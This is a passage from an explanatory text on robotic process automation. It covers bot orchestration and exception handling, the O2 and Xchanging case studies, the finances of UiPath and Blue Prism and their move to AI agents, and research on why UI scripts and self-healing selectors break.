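The second script may run as several bots at once. Each needs its own Windows desktop, because two bots on the same desktop would interfere with each other's keyboard input and active window. Companies therefore usually give every bot its own virtual machine, a simulated PC that shares a physical server with others. The accounting system handles each bot as it would another logged-in clerk.

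In Blue Prism's orchestrator, a central server controls the bots, and a shared database holds their scripts, the queues and the logs. For example, an administrator can schedule the mailbox script for nine every morning and have the entry script run if that succeeds, or another script if it fails.

When a bot takes an item, the orchestrator has to stop other bots from taking it too. Blue Prism's *Queue management* explains that the product locks the item so that no other session can retrieve it. The lock ends when the bot marks the item complete, marks it with an exception or postpones it. Locking lets the company add bots when invoices accumulate, without dividing the invoices among them in advance.

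The parts that bots share can become a bottleneck. By 2015, O2 had more than 160 bots, which processed between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month. At first, its virtual machines ran two to three times slower than the staff they replaced, partly because they were in Glasgow while the company's systems were in London and Slough. O2 needed about 16 weeks to fix this. The machine that coordinated the bots could handle 20 of them but failed when the number quadrupled. Speed also caused a problem during the first trial, when a bot completed so many transactions so quickly that O2's fraud and security team started looking for an intruder.

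### Exceptions and the main loop

The bot will fail to process some invoices, and the right response depends on why. A business exception is a problem with the data, such as an invoice without an amount. A system exception, which UiPath calls an application exception, is a technical failure, such as an accounting system that freezes before the form opens.

According to UiPath's *Orchestrator user guide*, the orchestrator retries after a system exception but, by default, not after a business exception. A frozen program may recover within a minute, so a retry could work. A missing amount will still be missing until somebody corrects the data. The developer chooses which type of exception each error produces. If the script labels a missing amount as a system exception, the bots will waste time retrying the same invoice.

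Retries also need a limit. ServiceNow's *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub* describes a maximum number of attempts, with a delay between them. If the last attempt fails, the item remains failed.

The loop below is for the second script. Its outline follows the template in UiPath's *High-Level Frameworks*, with a search for duplicates added:

```
LOAD the settings and FETCH the password
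LOG IN to the accounting system (after 3 failures, alert and stop)

repeat:
    TAKE the next item from the queue   (status: In Progress)
    if there is none, LOG OUT and stop

    if a value is missing or invalid: business exception

    SEARCH the accounts for this supplier and invoice number
    if a record exists with the same date and amount:
        MARK the item Successful and go to the next item
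    if a record exists with another date or amount: business exception

    OPEN a blank form, TYPE the values, press SAVE
    WAIT for the confirmation
    # a crash at this point leaves a saved record and an unfinished item
    MARK the item Successful

on a business exception:
    MARK the item Failed (business) and leave it for a clerk
    go to the next item

on a system exception:
    MARK the item Failed (system)
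    # the orchestrator puts a new copy in the queue, at most twice
    RESTART the accounting system, LOG IN, go to the next item
```

Suppose the virtual machine crashes just after the accounting system has saved invoice 20417. The orchestrator still lists the item as In Progress. According to UiPath, an item that stays in this state for about 24 hours becomes Abandoned. A reviewer can then mark it for retry, which creates a new item. The bot that takes the new item searches the accounts, finds the record and marks the item Successful without typing anything. Without this search, the bot would enter the invoice a second time, and the company might pay it twice. Blue Prism can instead restart the failed bot and mark the items it was working on, so that an administrator can examine them.

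A frozen screen can cause the same problem without anyone being involved. If the accounting system stops responding after the bot presses Save, the bot times out waiting for confirmation and cannot determine whether the system saved the invoice. It reports a system exception, and the orchestrator automatically queues the invoice again. The retry begins from the first step, so again only the search prevents a duplicate.

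The unique reference does not help in either case. UiPath exempts retried items from the rule because a retry carries the same reference as the original. Marking the item Successful before pressing Save would prevent the duplicate, but a crash between the two steps would lose the invoice. Because the orchestrator and the accounting system keep separate records, no order of the two steps is safe in every crash. The search makes repeating the transaction harmless, a property programmers call idempotence. If the script also emailed the supplier, that step would need its own check.

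The search can still miss duplicates. If the extraction model reads the invoice number as 20417 on one copy and 20477 on another, neither the reference nor the search will detect the duplicate. Two bots with copies of the same invoice under different references could also both search before either saves. The accounting system can prevent this second problem if it refuses to save the same supplier and invoice number twice. The bot should then treat the message "duplicate invoice number" as a business exception.

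Retrying one invoice at a time also works poorly when the accounting system is down for everybody. According to Chappell, a Blue Prism bot that repeatedly fails to reach an application can alert the other bots. They then stop and record where to resume, instead of overloading the application with more attempts.

### Attended and unattended bots

The invoice bot is unattended, which means it runs on a server with nobody present. An attended bot runs on a worker's PC, and the worker starts it. For example, a clerk could open an unusual invoice, decide which department should pay for it, and press a key to start the bot. The bot would then fill in the form, and the clerk would check the entries and press Save.

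An attended bot can be much simpler than an unattended one. It needs no queue, because the clerk chooses the next invoice, and it can report an exception by displaying a message. It can run under the clerk's login, whereas an unattended bot needs its own account and a way to get the password. But an attended bot occupies the clerk's screen while it works. If the clerk clicks on another window, the bot may type into the wrong program, so UiPath includes a command that blocks the user's mouse and keyboard.

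Experts disagree about whether scripts that run on the user's desktop count as RPA. Chappell calls them "simple RPA", as opposed to "enterprise RPA", which runs on servers. Lacity and colleagues exclude desktop scripts that assist staff, and reserve the term for software that replaces some or all of the work. The choice between a desktop script and an unattended bot depends mostly on where the task needs judgement. If a clerk must make a decision partway through every invoice, an unattended bot would send every invoice to the exception queue. If only one invoice in fifty needs a decision, the bot can enter the other 49 overnight and leave that one for a clerk in the morning.

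## The growth and consolidation of the RPA industry

Three companies led the early market for these tools. Alastair Bathgate and David Moss founded Blue Prism in Britain in 2001 to automate back-office work such as processing orders, claims and payments. Automation Anywhere began in San Jose, California, in 2003 as Tethys Solutions, a name it used until 2010. UiPath started in Bucharest in 2005 as DeskOver. Its founders, Daniel Dines and Marius Tîrcă, released their first UiPath product in 2013 and renamed the company in 2015.

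Blue Prism says it coined the name "robotic process automation" in 2012. The name was useful because IT departments associated this kind of software with screen scraping and homemade macros. Wayne Butterfield, who ran back-office services at O2, recalled that colleagues in IT thought of it as "unsupported macros created by keyboard warriors in darkened rooms". O2 bought Blue Prism's product anyway, for reasons that Lacity and colleagues explain in their case study.

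### The trial at Telefónica O2

O2 had already moved much of its back-office work to cheaper staff abroad. By 2009, 375 people in India were doing it for an outsourcing company, and only 50 remained in the UK. But Indian wages were rising, and the monthly workload had grown from about 400,000 transactions to more than a million. The contract also paid the outsourcer largely by the hour, so the outsourcer had little reason to use fewer people.

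O2 began by dropping or simplifying processes, which cut the headcount by 10%. In 2010 it tried bots on two simple, frequent tasks. One was the SIM swap, which replaces a customer's SIM card but keeps the same number. The other was adding a precalculated credit to a customer's account. Blue Prism's consultants built the bot and ran it on test accounts with real data. The trial took two weeks.

O2's IT department already had a business process management system (BPMS), which developers use to build new applications that carry each case from step to step, and it questioned the need for another tool. O2 therefore arranged a rival test. A second team used the BPMS to automate SIM swaps and one other process with similar characteristics. It succeeded too, and took only a week longer. The financial projections were much further apart:

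| | RPA | BPMS |
|---|---|---|
| Time to automate two processes | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Projected time until savings cover the cost | 10 months, for ten processes | Up to 3 years |
| Projected net benefit over three years | Nearly £1 million | Zero |

Lacity and colleagues attribute the gap to staffing. A BPMS project needed software developers from IT, whereas the back office could build bots by reassigning people from its process improvement team, with no effect on its budget. But O2 was still paying those people, and they could have been improving other processes, so the comparison reflects the back office's budget better than the cost to O2 as a whole.

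When O2 invited bids, five of the six companies that replied offered a BPMS, and only Blue Prism offered what Lacity and colleagues classify as RPA. O2 also asked its Indian outsourcer to run the automation and share the gains. The outsourcer considered the idea for six months and declined, because its business relied mainly on the wage difference between the two countries.

O2 then built the bots itself. Two back-office employees with no automation experience took a week's training and worked with a Blue Prism consultant for about a month. After roughly 12 weeks, they needed almost no help. A third employee joined them later. The number of bots rose from 20 to 75 and then passed 160. By April 2015, the bots were handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month across 15 core processes, about 35% of the back office's total. Some requests that had taken days now took minutes, and calls from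 customers checking on their requests fell by more than 80%.

About 250 of the outsourcer's staff still worked on the processes O2 had not automated. Lacity and colleagues estimate that the number would have been closer to 500 without the bots, which would mean each bot replaced about one and a half workers. O2 recovered its costs in 12 months, and its three-year return on investment was between 650% and 800%.

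### How far the O2 figures go

The return is hard to check because Lacity and colleagues publish neither the costs nor the calculation. If a project pays for itself in 12 months and the savings then stay level, it saves three times its cost in three years, a return of 200%. A return of 650% would require savings of seven and a half times the cost. O2's savings grew as it added bots, but its spending on licences and servers presumably grew too. Butterfield also mentioned savings of "two, three, or four million" without saying what period they covered.

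Blue Prism sponsored Lacity and colleagues, who write that they put the results first to convince potential customers of RPA's value. Many of the figures come from Butterfield, who was responsible for the project. This doesn't make the figures false, and Butterfield was also fairly critical, rating RPA's overall performance 5.5 out of 7 and saying that O2 could have expanded faster.

This single success shows that a company with enough repetitive work could run hundreds of thousands of transactions a month through the screens of its existing systems, with three of its own staff building the bots. It is not evidence of how often other companies would succeed, because the researchers chose a project already known to have gone well. O2 also had the advantage of unusually precise records of its clerical work. Its outsourcer had recorded to the second how long each process took over several years,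 so Butterfield could calculate in advance how many workers a bot would save.

### The labour-cost argument and the firms that sold it

RPA was sold as a further saving for companies that, like O2, had already cut costs by moving clerical work to countries with lower wages. *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) describes the claims that Xchanging, a British outsourcing company, heard when it was choosing a product in 2013. A bot would cost a third as much as an offshore worker and work around the clock without errors. Operations staff could automate a process in a few weeks without IT specialists.

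Xchanging bought Blue Prism's software for its insurance business, which processed policies and claims for Lloyd's of London and other insurers. By June 2015, Xchanging had 27 bots working on 14 core processes and was typically saving 30% per process. This was within the 20% to 40% range promised in RPA publications at the time, but below the roughly two thirds it would have saved if bots had replaced all the labour at a third of the price. The work also needed more specialists than the sales claims suggested. Ten of the 20 people who took part at various times came from the group's technology department.

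Blue Prism also sponsored this study, which has less complete evidence than the O2 study. The published table gives Xchanging's monthly volume as "120,000 cases??" (the question marks are in the original). Xchanging had another reason to praise the software, since it hoped to offer automation to its own customers.

Outsourcers and consultancies became an important sales channel. O2's outsourcer had rejected automation in 2010, but by 2015, according to Lacity and colleagues, Accenture, IBM, Tata Consultancy Services and Genpact had all developed substantial automation businesses. New firms such as GenFour resold Blue Prism licences and built the bots. A customer could buy the software directly, hire a consultancy to set it up, or pay an outsourcer for the finished work. Outsourcers that ignored bots risked losing contracts to competitors that used them to lower prices.

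This arrangement let the vendors reach many customers without employing many consultants. It also meant that much of the advice about whether to automate came from firms that earned money from automation, although two of them, EY and Deloitte, also published discouraging figures on projects that failed or never grew. The vendors still depend on others to build most of the bots. According to UiPath's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, professional services accounted for only 3% of the company's revenue in the year to January 2026. The company spent $683 million on sales and marketing that year and $385 million on research and development.

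### Venture funding and the 2021 flotation

In 2015, Sarah Burnett of the research firm Everest Group predicted that RPA would change outsourcing and lead to an "arms-race" in automation tools. The RPA vendor Blue Prism listed on AIM, London's junior stock market, in March 2016 at a value of £48.5 million, and its shares rose 44% on the first day. Its competitor Automation Anywhere raised $840 million in 2018 and 2019, reaching a valuation of about $6.8 billion.

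UiPath's valuation rose fastest. The company had about 250 business customers in late 2016 and 5,000 three years later.

| Date | Money raised by UiPath | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | $30 million | Not disclosed |
| March 2018 | $153 million | $1.1 billion |
| September 2018 | $225 million | $3 billion |
| April 2019 | $568 million | $7 billion |
| July 2020 | $225 million | $10.2 billion |
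| February 2021 | $750 million | $35 billion |

Two months after the last of these funding rounds, UiPath listed on the New York Stock Exchange. It raised $1.3 billion, one of the largest IPOs by an American software company at the time, and its shares rose 23% on the first day.

UiPath later lost most of its February 2021 valuation of $35 billion. *UiPath shares rebound as Wall Street warms to its AI-agent pivot* (Dina, 2026) put the company's market value near $6 billion in July 2026, down 83%, even after the shares had recovered from a 52-week low of about $9. Its revenue kept growing and reached $1.6 billion in the year to January 2026, but even on that revenue, a valuation of $35 billion would have been about 22 times annual sales. Investors in 2021 had paid for much more growth than UiPath achieved, although rising interest rates also pulled down the shares of many other software companies.

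### The sale of Blue Prism

Blue Prism soon lost its independence. By 2020 it had about 1,000 employees and annual revenue of £141 million. In September 2021, the private equity firm Vista agreed to buy it for £1.095 billion and merge it with another Vista company, TIBCO Software. SS&C Technologies, an American company that sells software and services to financial and healthcare firms, then made a rival bid.

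Bloomberg News' *SS&C to Buy Blue Prism for $1.6 Billion, Outbidding Vista* reports that Blue Prism's directors recommended SS&C's offer of 1,275 pence a share after months of competing bids. Jason Kingdon, Blue Prism's chairman and chief executive, said the deal would give the company more money for research and access to SS&C's 18,000 customers. SS&C (2022) completed the purchase in March 2022 and gave the price as about £1.25 billion. That was 14% more than Vista had offered and nearly nine times Blue Prism's 2020 revenue. Blue Prism had more than 2,000 customers at the time.

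SS&C had good reason to want its own RPA product, since banks, insurers and hospitals do a lot of the repetitive clerical work that suits bots. Other suppliers of business software also sell RPA alongside their main products, including Microsoft with Power Automate and ServiceNow with RPA Hub. This makes it harder for independent vendors such as UiPath and Automation Anywhere to compete, because they have to justify a separate purchase. A customer that already pays Microsoft for its office software can add bots without choosing and approving a new supplier.

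Of the three early leaders, Automation Anywhere is still private and UiPath is still listed in New York.

### From bots to agents

In 2024, the vendors began selling AI agents as well as bots. Automation Anywhere introduced its agents in June 2024, and UiPath previewed a tool for building them that October. In April 2025, UiPath launched Maestro, which extends the idea of the orchestrator by assigning the steps of a process to agents, bots or people. SS&C followed in April 2026 with Blue Prism WorkHQ, which also coordinates all three.

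The vendors have also bought AI companies. UiPath acquired WorkFusion, whose agents help banks check for financial crime. In 2025 Automation Anywhere bought Aisera, which makes agents for IT, HR and customer support, and in 2026 it bought the Norwegian chatbot company boost.ai.

The vendors had a strong reason to make this change. If a language model can operate a program from an ordinary instruction, a customer may no longer need a script or a tool for writing one. Wheatley (2026), in *UiPath beats on revenue but its stock tanks after-hours*, attributes the weakness of UiPath's shares in 2026 to fear that the company will lose customers to AI models.

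Dines, still UiPath's chief executive, argues that AI will increase demand for the company's products. He says that as companies give agents more important work, they will need software to coordinate and control them, and will still want bots for steps that must happen exactly the same way every time. This plausibly explains why a bank might keep its bots, but not why it would have to buy the controlling software from an RPA vendor, since AI companies and the bank's other business software suppliers can offer it too.

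UiPath also depends on models from possible competitors. In early 2026 it announced that its Screen Agent, which operates programs through their screens, had ranked first on a version of the OSWorld benchmark. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, which sells computer use directly to businesses.

AI products still bring in a small part of UiPath's income. The company measures its business mainly by annualized renewal run-rate (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions and its maintenance and support contracts. Quartr's *UiPath (PATH) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts ARR from AI products at nearly $200 million, about 11% of the $1.853 billion total in January 2026. That share is likely to rise, since 18 of the 20 largest deals in the quarter to July included AI, according to Dines. However, such deals can still consist mostly of ordinary bots.

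### UiPath's first annual profit

UiPath made its first full-year profit under standard US accounting rules (GAAP) in the year to January 2026, more than 20 years after Dines and Tîrcă started the company. Its net income was $282 million, compared with a loss of $74 million the year before, but $205 million of this came from a change in its tax accounting. Companies can use past losses to reduce future tax bills, but UiPath had left most of this benefit out of its accounts because it might never earn enough to use it. It now expects to, so it added the benefit to its profit all at once.

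UiPath's operating income, which excludes tax and interest, is a better measure of how the business is doing. It was $57 million, or 4% of revenue, after an operating loss of $163 million the year before. By then, the company had accumulated losses of $1.7 billion.

Profits continued to improve during 2026. *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs 'exactness, governance, and trust'* (Dina, 2026) reports operating income of $80 million for the three months to October, more than in the whole of the previous financial year. Revenue rose 12% to $461 million, and ARR rose 12% to $1.998 billion. Customers who had been with UiPath a year earlier were together spending 8% more, after subtracting the spending lost from those who had left or cut back. AI models have therefore not yet driven large numbers of customers away from UiPath.

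UiPath's managers said in September that customers were taking longer to decide as they weighed scripted automation against AI, according to StockStory's *Why UiPath (PATH) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026). The company's shares fell 16.4% that day. After the December results, they fell 11.2% in after-hours trading because of a disappointing outlook, according to the German market report *Erwartungen übertroffen* (2026). UiPath expects revenue of $502 million to $507 million for the three months to January 2027, only 4% to 5% more than a year earlier. Its finance chief, Hitesh Ramani, cited exchange rates and an unsettled economy.

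### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts for individual projects were more accurate than forecasts for the industry. O2 expected its first ten processes to pay for themselves in 10 months, and its larger programme did so in 12. Xchanging's savings fell in the middle of the range it had read about. Both companies were estimating the cost of work they already understood well, and they are among the successes that Blue Prism paid researchers to describe.

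Burnett correctly predicted that companies would compete hard over automation tools. UiPath's 2019 prediction that RPA and AI would become commodity tools within five years was less accurate. Customers see little difference between suppliers of a commodity, so competition normally drives its price down towards cost. Microsoft's entry moved the market in that direction, but UiPath still had a gross margin of 83% in the year to January 2026, meaning that it spent 17 cents on providing its software and services for every dollar of revenue.

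The most expensive mistake was the February 2021 valuation. Customers were then buying more bots every year, and investors seem to have assumed that this would continue for much longer than it did.

UiPath's recent forecasts have been more cautious. In March 2026 it predicted revenue of $1.754 billion to $1.759 billion for the year to January 2027. Its results so far and its outlook for the last quarter add up to between $1.791 billion and $1.796 billion, about 2% more. It has lowered its ARR forecast slightly, from at least $2.051 billion to at least $2.045 billion. If that forecast is correct, ARR will have grown by 10% to 11% over the year, which is respectable for an established software company but far below the growth that a $35 billion valuation required.

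## Why interface scripts break and how they are repaired

A bot can fail even if nobody has changed its script. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, McIntyre et al., 2024) describes a hospital whose bot broke after quarterly updates to the health-record system and whenever insurers changed their websites. The hospital eventually built an API for the bot to use instead.

The best measurements of such failures come from software testing and web data extraction. Testers record scripts that click through a website to check that it still works. Data companies write wrappers, programs that extract data from the pages of one particular site. Both depend on a page's layout and code, as bots do, and testers call selectors "locators".

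### Six kinds of failure

| What goes wrong | Example from the invoice task | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| The selector finds nothing | The vendor renames the amount box | The bot stops |
| The selector finds the wrong element | The script uses the fifth box, and the vendor adds a new box above it | The bot types the amount in the wrong box |
| The page is not ready | The list of suppliers is still loading | The bot stops, or chooses from the old list |
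| An unexpected dialog appears | A maintenance notice covers the Save button | The bot stops |
| The data format changes | A supplier starts writing 1.250 for what used to be 1,250 | The bot rejects the amount or enters 1.25 |
| The business rule changes | Invoices over 10,000 now need a second approval | The bot carries on under the old rule |

A script does not always stop at the step that needs repair. In *Visual Web Test Repair*, Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah (2018) give an example from an open-source address book. A new version put an extra page, with a Next button, in front of the form for adding a contact. The test stopped because it could not find the "First name" box. The selector for that box was still correct, but the test needed to click Next first. Once a tester had added the click, the test typed the company's name into the wrong box without any error, because the fifth input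 on the form was now "Nickname" instead of "Company".

A business rule may change without any change to the screen. If the finance department starts requiring a second approval by email, every selector still works and the bot keeps entering invoices that lack it. The bot can be corrected only if someone tells its developers about the new rule, as a manager would tell clerks.

### Visible stops and silent errors

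*Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of breakage by whether and when they stop the script. A direct breakage stops the script at the faulty step. A propagated breakage stops it at a later step. A silent breakage never stops it, so the script finishes without doing what its developer intended.

Silent errors do more damage than stoppages because they accumulate. Suppose a bot enters 340 invoices a day. If it stops one morning, the company has a day's backlog and a script to repair. If it types a wrong value for ten working days before anyone notices, staff have to check all 3,400 records because the log lists every one as successful. By then the company may have paid some of the invoices, and other programs may have copied the figures into reports and tax returns. At one company that Wornow and colleagues studied, a single wrongly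 processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so two full-time employees monitored the bot.

Most selector failures are easy to notice. In 695 of the 733 failures that Stocco and colleagues recorded, the selector found nothing, and in the other 38 it found the wrong element. All 38 eventually stopped the test, about a third of them at a later step. But test scripts are full of checks because testers write them to expose problems. An invoice bot with fewer checks could select the wrong element and still run to the end.

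Silent errors can also occur when the interface has not changed. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, used a fixed script to download breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal, running it twice, a week apart, for the same 69 patients. Every login, search and download step succeeded, but only 98.9% of the script's decisions about which documents to collect were correct. Since it collected every report it was supposed to, its mistakes must have been extra documents, such as duplicates or letters with similar names.

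### How often scripts break

Hammoudi recorded tests for eight open-source web applications and ran them on 453 successive versions, repairing any broken tests before moving to the next version. The test suites grew to between 36 and 57 tests per application, and tests broke 1,065 times, or a little over twice per version.

Selectors caused 74% of the breakages. The largest group, 45% of all breakages, occurred because an attribute had changed or disappeared. For example, one release of a website-building program renamed a box from `user_name` to `AdminUsername`. Some developers had changed only the capitalization. Selectors that relied on an element's position accounted for another 23%. Hammoudi counted each cause separately, so one complicated selector could contribute three breakages, which probably raises the selectors' share.

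Another 15% of the breakages involved values and actions, such as a new required field or an option missing from a drop-down list. Pop-ups caused 5%, changes in whether a page reloaded caused 4%, and changes in how long users stayed logged in caused 3%.

Scripts break more often on popular websites. In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Zhang, Yao and colleagues took recordings that people had made in mid-2023 of tasks on 120 live sites, and converted the longest task for each site into a script. By late 2024, all 120 scripts failed. The researchers repaired each one until it ran successfully at least twice. When they tried the scripts again about six months later, 98 of the 120 had broken again.

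In the first round, most scripts had several faults. Fragile or ambiguous selectors affected 99 of them, and small changes to the page, often side effects of unrelated work, affected 69. Outdated data, such as dates that had passed, affected 42, and 30 no longer followed the site's sequence of steps. In the second round, small page changes caused the most failures, with 50, followed by selectors, with 24.

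These rates are probably higher than a company would see in its own accounting system. Shops and travel sites redesign their pages often, and a long script has more places to break. Hammoudi's applications are closer to office software, but they are open-source, and their developers may rename things more freely than a vendor with large corporate customers would.

### One release and fifty bots

A simple calculation shows why even reliable selectors cause regular work. Suppose that a bot uses 30 selectors, and that each has a 1% chance of breaking when the vendor releases a new version. The bot survives only if all 30 do. If the breakages are independent, the probability of this is

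0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

A company with 50 such bots should therefore expect about 13 to break at each release. With four releases a year, only about 30% of the bots would get through the year without a repair. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed rate of breakage per selector. At 0.1%, one or two of the 50 bots would break at each release, and at 3%, about 30 would.

Real breakages are not independent, because a vendor that adopts a new web framework may rename every box on a form at once. Stocco and colleagues' data allow a rough check. They ran 2,672 tests, counting each test once per release of the application, with 121,555 statements in total. The 733 breakages amount to about 0.6% of statements, not far from the assumed 1%. If these breakages had been independent, they would have affected about 24% of the tests. They affected only 12%, but about 80% of those tests broke in more than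 one place, compared with the roughly 13% expected under independence. A company can therefore expect fewer broken bots than the formula gives, but more repairs on each.

Bots can also break together. If all 50 log in through the same page, one change to that page stops them all. The long-run average could still be 13 breakages per release, but three releases might pass quietly before a fourth stops every bot, which is much harder to staff for.

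For popular websites, 1% is too low an estimate of the chance that a line will break. Zhang and colleagues' scripts averaged about 20 lines, and 18% of the scripts still worked after six months. If every line had been equally likely to break, independently of the others, each would have had about an 8% chance of breaking in those six months.

### Choosing selectors that last

Developers can prevent some failures by choosing better selectors. A tool can describe the same element in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues ranked these from most to least stable, as modern recorders do. For a login button, their program tries the id first, then the name, then another attribute such as the type, and later the visible text and the position in the page. A selector must also match only one element, and one based on type may match a dozen because most ordinary buttons have the type "button".

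The ranking also rests on an assumption about how website developers behave. Some of the changes that broke the repaired scripts had altered or removed ids, and others had altered `data-testid` attributes, which developers add specifically for tests. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers add such attributes to every interactive element. This is sensible for a company that tests its own website, but the owner of an invoice bot that runs on a vendor's website can only ask the vendor to add them.

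If no single attribute is enough, a selector can combine several conditions in XPath, a notation for finding elements in the DOM. The crudest XPath gives the full route from the top of the page, such as `/html/body/div[2]/form/div[4]/input`. It breaks if the vendor adds or removes almost anything along the route. Researchers have built a tool called ROBULA that generates more robust paths, as Hammoudi notes. The principle is to include as little of the page's structure as possible. A generator can start with a path that matches everything and add conditions until only the amount box is left:

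```
//*                            every element on the page
//input                        every input box and button
//input[@name='amount']        only the amount box
```

The last path still works if the vendor moves the box to another part of the form, but it fails if the vendor renames it. An anchor on the label "Amount" fails only when somebody rewords or moves the label.

A list of fallback selectors helps because different selectors fail for different reasons, but the last ones on the list are dangerous. A selector based on position nearly always finds something, so if the better selectors fail, the bot may type the amount into whatever box is now fifth. It is safer to run all the selectors every time and compare the results. If the name and label match one box and the position matches another, the bot can use the box that the name and label match and report the discrepancy. If the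 name and label match different boxes, the bot should stop.

### Waiting, and dealing with dialogs

An explicit wait pauses a script until a stated condition is true, but the script can still fail if that condition doesn't ensure that the element is ready. Zhang and colleagues' scripts used explicit waits throughout, but 26 of the 120 failed because Selenium, the browser automation tool that ran them, treated an element as ready when it was not. Often another element was covering it.

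They describe a subtler case on a travel site that asks for the ages of two children. The script chooses an age for the first child, opens the second list and looks for "7 years old". The first list is still in the DOM for a moment, so the script may find the option there. By the time it clicks, that list has gone and the click fails. Waiting for "7 years old" to appear does not help, because the first list already contains it. The developer has to make the script wait until the first list has disappeared, or search only inside the second.

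Scripts need a separate rule for dialogs. Zhang and colleagues closed cookie notices before each test, but pop-ups from the sites themselves still disrupted eight scripts. A developer can give the bot a list of known dialogs and the right button for each. For any other dialog, the bot should save a screenshot and stop. A bot that always presses OK will get past a maintenance notice, but it will also accept a warning such as "This invoice may be a duplicate. Save anyway?"

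### Checking what the bot reads and writes

The methods above mostly keep scripts from stopping. Catching silent errors requires checking the data, which wrapper researchers were working on in the 1990s. Regression testing reruns a program and compares its output with a stored correct answer. Kushmerick (1999), in *Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance*, explains that this works badly on a live site because the content changes as well as the layout. A share price that differs from yesterday's may be an error or a real change.

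Kushmerick's program, RAPTURE, therefore compared general properties of the output with those of earlier, correct output. These included the number of words, their average length, and the proportion of characters that were digits or HTML code. On 27 websites, it did substantially better than standard regression testing. Lerman, Minton and Knoblock report in *Wrapper Maintenance* (2003) that the proportion of HTML alone revealed almost every change, presumably because a wrapper that misses its target tends to pick up pieces of the page's code.

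Lerman and colleagues added patterns that their program learned from correct examples, such as that a street address usually begins with a number followed by a capitalised word. They checked 27 wrappers every seven to ten days for ten months. The program detected 35 of the 37 changes to the sites' layout or data, or to the wrappers themselves. It also raised 13 false alarms. One occurred because most share prices had fallen on the day of the correct sample and risen on the day of the test, so the plus and minus signs looked wrong. Similar checks later appeared in commercial products, including Denodo's *Verification Environment*, which periodically tests each wrapper.

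An invoice bot writes data as well as reading it, so it needs a check after saving. It can open the saved record and compare the supplier, number, date and total with the values in the queue. The company can also compare the total amount that left the queue each day with the total that reached the accounts. This second check takes little work and does not depend on the bot's selectors if the accounting system produces its own daily total. It will not detect an amount that was already wrong in the queue.

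### Selectors that repair themselves

Some tools offer "self-healing" selectors. When the stored selector finds nothing, the tool chooses the most similar element on the page and continues. A typical design has four steps:

1. While the bot is working correctly, the tool stores many properties of each element, such as its id, label, type and neighbours.
2. When a selector fails, the tool lists the elements on the new page that could replace the missing one.
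3. It scores each candidate by how many of the stored properties match.
4. If the best score is above a threshold, the bot uses that element, and the tool may save a new selector for it.

This works well if the vendor has only renamed the box. But suppose that invoice 20417 is for 250.00, made up of 200.00 plus 25% tax. The old form had one box, "Amount", for the total including tax. In the new version, the vendor replaces it with two boxes, "Net amount" and "Total payable", and the system calculates the total if the second box is empty. With an invented but plausible scoring rule, the tool compares the new boxes as follows:

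| Stored property of the old box | Maximum points | "Net amount" | "Total payable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Id is `amount` | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Label is "Amount" | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Directly below the invoice date | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **1** |

An ordinary selector would find nothing, so the bot would stop, and a developer would open the form and see the two new boxes. If the threshold is 4, the self-healing selector chooses "Net amount". The bot types 250.00 there, the accounting system adds 25% tax, and the record shows a total of 312.50. The bot receives its confirmation, marks the item Successful and does the same with the next invoice. If the company pays the totals in its accounts, it overpays this supplier by 62.50.

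Raising the threshold to 6 would stop the bot here, but it would also stop it when a change is harmless. If the vendor had kept a single box and renamed it "Invoice amount", with the id `invoice-amount`, that box would also score 5. The score measures only how similar the boxes look in the page's code, so in this example it is the same whether or not the meaning has changed. A check after saving would catch the error only if the bot read the saved total, because the "Net amount" box contains the intended 250.00.

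Lerman and colleagues documented errors of this kind in a program that repaired wrappers automatically. It searched the changed page for text with the same format as the old data, chose among the matches by their position and surroundings, and learned new extraction rules from the result. On average, 90% of the values returned by the repaired wrappers were correct. On a stock market site, however, the program sometimes mistook the opening price or the day's highest price for the current one. After one real change to that site, the repaired wrapper returned correct trading volumes but no correct share prices. A format check cannot catch this error because opening and current prices have the same format.

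One safeguard is to have the tool propose repairs instead of making them. Vista, a program by Stocco and colleagues, saves pictures of the elements during a correct run. When the test runs on a new version, Vista compares each element with its saved picture before the test acts on it, so it can also detect when a selector has found the wrong element. It then looks for a replacement on the same page or a neighbouring one, and a tester confirms or rejects the suggestion. Its suggested repairs were correct for 81% of the breakages. In *WATERFALL*, Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco (2016) propose making repairs through the intermediate versions between two releases, where each change is smaller, but a bot's owner rarely has access to those versions.

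Language models can also write repairs. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, one model fixed 81 of the 98 scripts that had broken again. The researchers counted a repair as successful if the script got past the step where it had stopped, so typing 250.00 into "Net amount" would also have counted.

A company can also limit self-healing to steps where a wrong choice soon becomes visible. If the bot opens the wrong menu, the invoice form does not appear and the next step fails, but if it types an amount in the wrong box, every later step may still succeed. The developer can allow self-healing for menus and links, and make the bot stop whenever it cannot find a box that affects a payment.

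## What maintenance costs and why projects fail

The most widely repeated statistic about RPA, that 30 to 50% of initial projects fail, comes from *Get ready for robots*, a 2016 brochure from the consultancy EY. In it, Chris Lamberton writes that EY had delivered RPA projects in 20 countries and had "seen as many as 30 to 50%" of initial projects fail. The brochure gives no number of projects and no definition of failure, which might include bots that went live three months late, saved less than planned or were scrapped. EY probably also saw more than its share of failures, since companies often called it in after a first attempt had gone wrong.

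The brochure attributes the failures to ten common mistakes rather than to the technology. Four concern the business, such as having no business case or leaving the project to the IT department. The other six concern the project itself, such as starting with a highly complex process. The list may be right, but EY sold help with avoiding these mistakes and offers no data to show that the technology was not at fault.

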